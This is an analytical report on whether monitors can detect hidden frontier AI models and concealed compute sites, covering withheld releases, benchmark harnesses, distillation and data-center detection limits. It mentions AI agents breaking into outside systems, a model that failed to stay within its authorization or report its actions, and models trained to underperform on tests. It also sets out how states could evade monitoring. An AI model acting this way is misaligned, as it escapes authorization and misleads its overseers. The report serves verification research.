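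On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s account, carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, adds that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. OpenAI therefore had a model that was in some ways stronger than any its customers could use, and outsiders know this only because the company told them.

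OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's table of models lists six numbered versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI released between August 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 28 to 98 days. A 75-day gap is well within that range, so the release date would not have made the model stand out.

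OpenAI has also published a model's work without releasing the model. In October 2026 it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an internal model had produced when given roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose both.

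Mathematicians can still check the results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. A valid proof doesn't show who or what wrote it. A person also edited at least one of the manuscripts for readability. But faking the whole collection would have taken hundreds of unpublished discoveries in several fields. If most of the results hold up, they are good evidence of a capability that nobody outside OpenAI can test directly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the company was working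 to release the model but had given no date.

A developer can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's own tests had found the model significantly better than an earlier one at finding software weaknesses and building attacks on them. Someone who tested only the public version could have badly underestimated the model.

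### How long models stay internal

Published estimates of the delay between having a model and releasing it are hard to compare because they measure from different starting points. The figures for the first three models below come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The last is based on 7 August, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) made the model's cyber risk public, and 3 September, when the model launched.

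| Model | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | Earliest known internal version | Release | 10 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | Published test results, with no general release | 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public warning about its cyber capabilities | First release | 27 days |

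The delay for GPT-6 Astra is a minimum, because OpenAI had the model before it issued the warning. Buck and Anders think delays have generally shortened because of competition, and they doubt OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months. They expect delays to lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead to feel safe. Their best-known number, 2.5 months, is a guess at how much foresight a researcher would gain by joining an AI company. It covers safety practices and training methods as well as model capability, so it is not an estimate of how far ahead internal models are.

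Calendar time may also understate the difference in capability. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that companies increasingly have internal systems well ahead of their public ones. Their example is an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not be released for months. Some researchers expect more of this. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The sample is small, and the answers are predictions.

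### Firms with customers and states without them

A firm that withholds a model gives up revenue, and its users may move to a rival. The loss may be especially unwelcome now. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may end up on different release schedules while both prepare to sell shares to the public. The firm can limit the loss by using the withheld model for its own research. It can also train a cheaper model on the withheld model's outputs and sell that, which one of the interviewed researchers expected companies to do. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had a replacement on sale seven weeks later.

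A state program that builds models for intelligence or military work loses no customers by keeping them secret. It gives up some prestige and feedback from millions of users, but can keep nearly everything else that makes the models valuable.

The lack of a release is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden model for a firm than for a state program. Suppose a firm with a stronger finished model releases it within a year 80% of the time, and a state program does so 5% of the time. For the firm, a year without a release has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which would lower a 20% estimate that it has such a model to 5%. For the state program, the ratio is 0.95, and the estimate would fall only to 19%.

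A state that took over an existing company would find a lack of new releases harder to explain. If a developer had released a new version every two months and then stopped, the change would be as noticeable as when physicists stopped writing about fission in the early 1940s. The state could avoid this by keeping the public products on sale while a separate team built the secret model.

Unreleased models can also become public by accident. According to Mint, many of the publicly known incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems involved models the company never meant to release. Some of the affected organisations, including the United Nations, discovered the intrusions on their websites. A secret program that let its models reach the internet would run the same risk.

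### What outsiders can test

A model's capabilities are hardest to fake when anyone can download it, because testers can run it on their own computers, as often as they like, on problems the developer never sees. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models, which customers can use but not download.

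Testers can also give new problems to a closed model, but the developer controls the computers that run it and can change the model at any time. A score therefore applies only to the version tested on that date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI models on novel puzzles, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than a preview it had tested earlier.

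Demonstrations and self-reported scores give outsiders the least to check. A company can choose which examples to show and which rivals to compare itself with. Even an honest company can get a misleading result. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. It then built a new internal version of the test because of concerns that the model's training data might have included test material.

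Outside tests are not always fully independent either. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, became public only after one of the company's models had set a record on it.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A score can also mislead when nobody has cheated. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games, all solvable by people, in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal on its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the foundation considers both valid.

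The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These condense long conversations and preserve the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read.

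| How much the model reasons before acting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's setup with no reasoning than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

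The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%. Many people then compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a factor of eight instead of thirteen. This is still a very large jump. ARC Prize calls it a step change but does not claim that the model has reached human-level general intelligence.

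The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing two developers because each model worked under the same conditions. A monitor judging what OpenAI could do with the model is better off using the 99.9% score, since the company would use its own tools.

### Capability copied from another firm

A developer can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model can then do much of what the original does, and a test of its abilities will not show where they came from. Anyone who uses the new model still has those abilities, so the test result remains a valid lower bound on capability. But the test overstates the developer's skill, because the developer might be unable to reach the same level alone or go beyond it.

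Buck and Anders think developers probably trained today's open-weight models with a lot of distillation. If so, comparing scores underestimates how far behind those developers are in their own methods. Buck and Anders do not measure how much distillation took place.

Distillation also gives leading developers a reason to hide their best models. One interviewed researcher predicted that companies would keep their largest models private, partly to stop others copying them, and sell smaller models distilled from them. Developers who depend on copying would then fall behind, but outsiders would see less of what the leaders had.

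### Models that score low

A developer that wants to look weaker than it is could train a model to underperform or limit how testers can use it. On ARC-AGI-3, the same GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort in the standard harness, so testers who could use only the low setting would have recorded less than a third of its maximum-effort score. GPT-6 Astra's public refusals on cyber tasks have a similar effect, although OpenAI announced them and has an obvious safety reason for them.

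A poor test result is much weaker evidence than a good one. Scher and Thiergart say that states testing each other's models under a treaty would have to know they had been given the right model, protect both sides' secrets and use tests that measure the capability in question. Secure areas inside AI chips could help with the first two by showing that the tested code and parameters match those in use, but the chips available when Scher and Thiergart wrote might not withstand attacks by a determined state. Even a match would not reveal that a model had been trained to do badly, and they consider the science of testing too young to verify many important properties.

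Downloadable models are easier to check for hidden capability because outsiders can choose their own settings, try different prompts and train the model further to see whether it performs better. They cannot do all of this with a model that stays on its developer's servers.

### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models are behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. It found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months, or 7 points.

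For example, in Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6. But the uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the average gap across many models is more reliable than a comparison of any two.

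Other measurements, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), give longer lags, depending on the subject and on whether developers could have seen the tests.

| Source | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
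| Epoch AI, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The October 2026 figure appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier models, so by its tests open models have been catching up on cyber tasks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap looks considerably smaller on public tests than on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not. The post's data are imperfect, and some of the "private" tests were not fully private.

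All of these figures compare models that testers could use. Epoch AI's table lists one Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased, and it has no score. If closed developers' internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, while open developers released everything at once, the real gap between them would be about seven months instead of four. If a state had a secret model better than all of these, none of the figures would change. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

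Any state or firm with enough chips to run the best open-weight model has at least roughly the capability that the best closed models offered four to ten months earlier. A claim to be at that level proves very little, because the claimant could have downloaded the open-weight model and renamed it.

### Rating the indicator

| Evidence | Cost to suppress | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|
| That a developer has a stronger unreleased model | Low for a state, moderate for a firm with close rivals | Low |
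| Abilities of a downloadable model | Low before release, high afterwards | High if it beats every existing open model, low if it does not |
| Abilities of a model on the developer's servers | Low | Moderate |
| Results that outsiders can check without the model, such as proofs of open problems | Low | High |
| Whether a developer achieved a capability without copying | Low | Moderate |

A downloadable model is hard to hide after its release because the developer cannot recall the copies. Faking a closed model is moderately hard because the developer would need steady access to someone else's better model, and that model's owner might notice the traffic. Withholding a model is moderately hard for a firm with close rivals because it loses months of sales. A firm with a clear lead would lose less, closer to what a state would lose.

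## Which hidden projects would escape notice

A developer can keep a finished model on its own servers, but the chips that trained it had to sit in a building, draw power and give off heat. Whether an outsider would notice them depends mostly on how many there are.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten asked what distinguishes a computing site from ordinary buildings at sizes of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They first assumed that the owner makes no effort to hide the site.

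A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat. Removing that heat takes large water-cooled chillers or tall arrays of cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But 3% of a million buildings is still 30,000, so a monitor has to judge the size of the cooling equipment as well as its presence.

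At 1,000 H100-equivalents the heat falls to about 1 MW, which air-cooled chillers can handle. These are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, the same ones that hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use. At 100 H100-equivalents the facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of the kind that serve 43% of American commercial buildings.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents gives off ten times as much heat as the 10,000-chip site, and it also needs heavy power lines. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images already show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which draw comparable power. An owner could bury the lines, but digging the trenches would take a long time and would also show up in satellite images.

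| H100-equivalents | Power, at 10 MW per 10,000 | What sets the site apart | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, power lines | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable | May well escape |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little | Much harder to find | Hiding takes little effort |
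| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing visible from outside | Not detectable from outside | No need to hide it |

The smaller sites can still handle large training runs. Scher and colleagues calculated how long sites of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their proposed treaty would ban training. It would take under three hours with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a day with 10,000, about 12 days with 1,000 and 117 days with 100. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computing. At the same rate, a 1,000-chip site that looks like a hotel from the air could do that much in about seven weeks.

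### How good is the 10 MW limit?

Much of the evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from a single classifier, which Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers. It found every site above 10 MW in his test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university cluster.

The largest site the classifier missed had 3.2 MW, so the sample doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW it becomes reliable. A perfect score on a small sample also doesn't establish perfect detection. If the sample had included 20 large sites, for example, finding all 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%. The sites were also already known, so the test measured how well the software recognises data centers when no one is trying to fool it.

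Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure comes from this single analysis. They take it as proof that sites of that size can be detected, not that smaller ones can't be. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

They are less sure about deliberately hidden sites. They say monitors cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The only upper limit they give is the number of chips that nobody has traced to an owner, on the order of a million.

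An outsider learns little from other physical signs. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, which the owner can cut off from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion about a known site but can't locate an unknown one.

### Why the limit moves

These sizes will change as chips get more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. The servers for 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that pace, the same computing would need about 81 MW after one year, 51 MW after two and 32 MW after three. The power needed would fall to Clymer's 10 MW limit in about five and a half years.

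Epoch AI's forecast for Google's site in Omaha implies nearly the same pace of improvement, about 1.65-fold a year until 2028. The forecast uses Epoch AI's own estimates of chip efficiency, so it is not separate confirmation.

A concealer gets the benefit of more efficient chips only by buying new ones, which monitors follow most closely. A state limited to domestic chips may have to hide more power use. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared two 400 MW data centers, one with Nvidia's H200 and one with Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. The Huawei site could do about 57% as much computing, so it would need about 1.7 times the power for the same work. Goldman Sachs's figures for Chinese chips in general imply three to ten times the power.

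Better algorithms lower the limit further, because they reduce the computing a given capability needs each year. The pace is uncertain, but if algorithms halved the computing requirement annually, on top of the gain in efficiency, a capability that needs 130 MW today would need about 13 MW in two years and 4 MW in three.

That calculation holds the capability fixed, but leading developers keep advancing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If chips become 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed to keep up grows about 2.6-fold a year, assuming training runs do not get longer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading site in mid-2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest training run could use around 2.5 million by late 2027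 if current trends hold.

Hiding a project that aims at a fixed level of capability gets easier every year, while hiding one that aims to lead gets harder. Much of the disagreement about hidden projects comes from some people picturing the first kind and others the second.

### Training spread over many sites

A concealer could also divide a project among sites too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each 5,000-chip cluster. Such a cluster needs about 6 MW, which many existing data centers could supply, so the project might not need new buildings.

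Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, each chip works on part of the data and shares its adjustments to the model with the others several times a second. Every connection along the way adds a delay, light travels through optical fibre at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and a long line can carry much less data than the cables inside a building.

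DiLoCo reduces the bandwidth needed to train a model across several sites by letting each site train its own copy and merging the copies only occasionally. Clark's *Import AI 398* describes an improved version from Google DeepMind in early 2025 that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. It sends part of the model at a time, continues training during the exchange, and shrinks each number sent from 32 bits to 4. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a complete exchange at 4 bits is 50 gigabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second line would carry in 40 seconds, compared with more than five minutes at 32 bits.

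The models trained in these tests were much smaller than those that worry governments. DeepMind's researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, with little loss of quality, and only simulated larger ones. The company Prime Intellect used an open version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion parameters.

Some large developers already train across several sites. Google used more than one data center for its first Gemini model, and Microsoft has signed fibre contracts worth over $10 billion to connect its sites, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel. But in 2025, Transformer reported that companies with nothing to hide were still struggling to find enough power for giant single sites. It inferred that spreading training across sites must be considerably less efficient, although it could not say by how much.

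The most optimistic figure comes from Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, which repeats the claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities since December 2025 reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. This promotional figure is weak evidence about training a leading model. The network also has about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so it is a poor template for a secret project.

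A concealer has to make up for the efficiency penalty with more chips. Losing 2% of efficiency would raise a requirement of 100,000 chips to about 102,000, losing 25% to about 133,000, and losing half to 200,000. Smaller sites are easier to hide, but the extra chips make the purchases harder to hide.

Splitting a project across many sites gives monitors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had a 5% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one came to light would be 64%. A single large site with a 50% chance of exposure would be safer for the concealer, unless each small site's risk were below about 3.4%. However, exposing one 6 MW site would reveal only 5,000 chips, and the owner could say that they belonged to a bank or a university.

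Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated trial and feedback, needs fewer exchanges between chips than the earlier stage of training. It is therefore easier to spread across sites, which may help hidden projects escape notice. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil told the publication Transformer that researchers do not yet understand this kind of training as well as the earlier stage. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still listed training over slow connections among the trends that would determine how long current enforcement methods last.

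### Keeping the evidence consistent

A hidden project has to keep its chips, buildings, power and staff consistent with one cover story. A state that disguises a data center as a smelter needs front companies to buy the chips and a utility that records the load as industrial. The builders have to keep quiet about what they installed, and the researchers need a plausible employer. Trucks would also need to bring ore and take away metal.

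Purchases, construction and power supply each add people to a hidden project. Suppose 30 people work on the purchases, 500 on the building, 20 at the utility and 200 in research. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaving a public trace, the chance of at least one trace in a year is 53%, compared with 18% for the researchers alone. Over three years, the chance for the whole group is 89%. A state can lower these odds, as it did with the secret lithography laboratory in Shenzhen, where few people knew enough to give the project away.

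In their study of underwater sites, Teague and colleagues point out that a state could protect its cover story by keeping fishing boats away or setting up exclusion zones, but that the harder it tried, the more suspicion it would attract.

Comparing several kinds of evidence helps monitors only if the evidence is independent, and some evidence that looks independent is not. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates how many chips OpenAI uses by converting the megawatts OpenAI added each year into chips, based on the mix of products Nvidia sold that year. OpenAI's chip count and megawatts would therefore agree because one was calculated from the other.

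Treating a repeated sign as independent evidence can make an estimate too high. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, raise a 20% estimate to 94%. If the second only repeats the first, the estimate should be 67%.

Concealers can also make the signs of a project dependent on each other by using one cover story to explain several of them, which helps them more than a separate disguise for each sign. Koopmanschap and Barten's advice to combine satellite images with power records works for a data center in a plain warehouse. But if the data center is in a converted smelter, a concealer can claim that the smelter is still running, which would explain both the large substation and the steady load.

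Monitors do best with evidence from people who share neither an employer nor a reason to mislead. Company statements and permits often trace back to the same owner, and the Federation of American Scientists would not rely on them without satellite images. Nvidia's accounts and a neighbour's noise complaint come from unrelated sources, so anyone hiding a project would have to deal with each separately.

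### Three cases

The table shows what a monitor with open sources could expect to see in three different situations.

| Indicator | A firm hides a better model | A state hides 100,000 chips | A state pretends to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Few details, as at most rivals | Some specialists may stop publishing | Many papers, few that others can reproduce |
| Hiring | No change | Known specialists move or drop out of sight | Advertisements with no matching recruits |
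| Chips | No change | A national total with no clear user | Announced orders without deliveries |
| Construction | No change | An apparent factory, or many small sites | Halls that may be empty |
| Electricity | No change | A load with an industrial explanation | Heaters, perhaps only on inspection days |
| Releases | None for weeks or months | None, at little cost to the state | Nothing better than existing models |

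A firm that keeps a better model to itself can use the chips, buildings and staff it already has. The physical evidence looks the same whether or not the model exists, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Outsiders may not even be sure who uses a known site. For example, Epoch AI still labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site "speculative".

A firm can hide a training run among its ordinary computing work if the run is small relative to its capacity. Patel and Nishball estimate that 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about four days. Outsiders would not notice the lost capacity. A run 50 times as large would occupy the same chips for 200 days. If the firm had no other chips, it would have trouble serving its customers, who might notice slower answers or tighter usage limits. A firm with several sites could more easily keep serving customers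 during the run.

If the firm needed a new site for the model, it would leave more traces. American developers often hide behind holding companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that Meta has used one called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview sells a tracker of such projects, so it has reason to praise its own methods, but it found more than 500 planned sites despite the false names. A holding company can hide the owner for some months but does little to hide the building.

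A firm could probably hide a better model for a few months. After that, rivals' releases would add commercial pressure to reveal it, and staff who changed jobs would take what they knew with them. The firm's own agents might also expose the model by breaking into outside systems, as OpenAI's unreleased models did in 2026.

A hidden state project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would now be small beside Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million, but it would still cost about $5 billion by Epoch AI's estimate of construction and equipment costs.

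For a state such as China, the chips are the easiest part of a hidden project. The project would need about 9% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that outsiders attribute to China but cannot assign to particular buildings. A state with few chips would have to import the whole amount. Smugglers have brought that many chips into China, but analysts noticed within a year or two.

A building is easiest to spot during construction, so a state that began before anyone was looking has an advantage. Teague and colleagues make this point about seabed power cables, which leave no distinctive sign if the state finished laying them before monitoring began. A monitor can search old satellite images of a building on land, but only after something has drawn attention to the site. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it, but open-source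 monitors have no right to inspect them. A project on a military base would be even harder to detect, because fences, guards and restricted airspace are normal there.

People remain the hardest part of the project to hide, because it needs a few hundred specialists and some will be known abroad. Recruiting unknown graduates and restricting travel would reduce the risk of discovery but not remove it.

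Outsiders would probably know that such a state had enough chips for the project, and might suspect from missing specialists that it existed. They would be much less likely to find where it was housed, especially if the state had converted an existing plant or spread the chips over 20 small sites.

A state that wants rivals to believe it is ahead in AI can create most of that impression cheaply by buying papers, posting vacancies, announcing chip orders and inviting journalists into a data hall. A convincing site the size of a real 100,000-chip data center, but without the chips, would cost about $1.7 billion at Epoch AI's rate for land, buildings and utilities. A year's electricity for heaters to imitate the chips' heat would add perhaps $75 million.

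Chips are the first weak point in the story, because 100,000 of them would have to appear in someone's deliveries, and Nvidia's accounts would not show them. A state could instead claim to have made the chips itself. Outsiders know least about domestic production, so that claim would last longer, until someone obtained one of the chips or asked where the memory had come from.

A state that falsely claims to lead in AI is most likely to be caught when outsiders ask for results. If it renamed an open-weight model, it would be months behind the best closed models, and if it secretly passed questions to a rival's closed model, it would only match that rival. It could more easily exaggerate its ability by a small amount. For example, it could use far more computing on each answer than a normal user would, or have human experts correct the answers first, although testers could catch the experts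 by demanding many answers quickly. It could not appear clearly ahead on unsolved problems without having the ability it claimed.

A state may also claim that it has a superior model but that the model is too secret to show. This claim is easy to make, and no outsider can disprove it. A monitor should give it very little weight, since a state would say the same with or without the model. Governments under pressure may react more strongly, as the United States did in the 1950s when it feared a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union.

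### Can monitors rule out a hidden project?

Specialists disagree about how worrying spread-out training is. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the regulation of computing power, told Transformer that the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, governments can track their chip purchases, and cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing power from them. Transformer adds that each site would still be too big to keep secret. An owner who made the sites small enough to hide would have to connect them with fibre lines, which also take large construction projects.

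Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, writing that states may find it difficult to detect secret efforts, such as work inside military facilities, even with satellites and other intelligence. Their judgment of each method is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's. They consider satellite images very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. Their proposed treaty would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, so for most clusters it would rely on sales records, inspections and informants.

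These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Heim and Pilz describe a government tracking companies, which it can order to hand over their records, while Scher and colleagues consider one state checking another that controls its own records. Transformer's argument also assumes that leading models will need ever more computing, so it is persuasive for a project that wants to lead but weak for one content with today's level.

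In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking to deal with uncertainty about hidden projects. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, one recording network traffic and the other physical measurements such as power. The remaining three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements because they consider them less robust.

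States could set up the three layers that depend on people fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The chip-based layers still need research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them. Monitoring devices also cover only the chips they are installed on, so chips that a state bought earlier and never declared would go unnoticed unless a person, a record or an image revealed them.

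Ruling out a hidden project is very difficult. A monitor might put the chance of a hidden 100,000-chip project at 20% and believe that open sources would expose such a project 60% of the time. If a thorough search finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 9%. To bring it below 1%, the monitor would need methods that expose such a project 96% of the time. Nobody has shown a detection rate close to that for a project whose owner is trying to hide it. A state that hides a large project may therefore be taking a bad risk, even though its rivals cannot be sure that no such project exists.

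Tracking chips from the factory would make the problem smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored building, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. After that, a state could not add to its hidden chips or replace those that failed. No such system exists now, and each quarter manufacturers make more chips that could be diverted to hidden sites.
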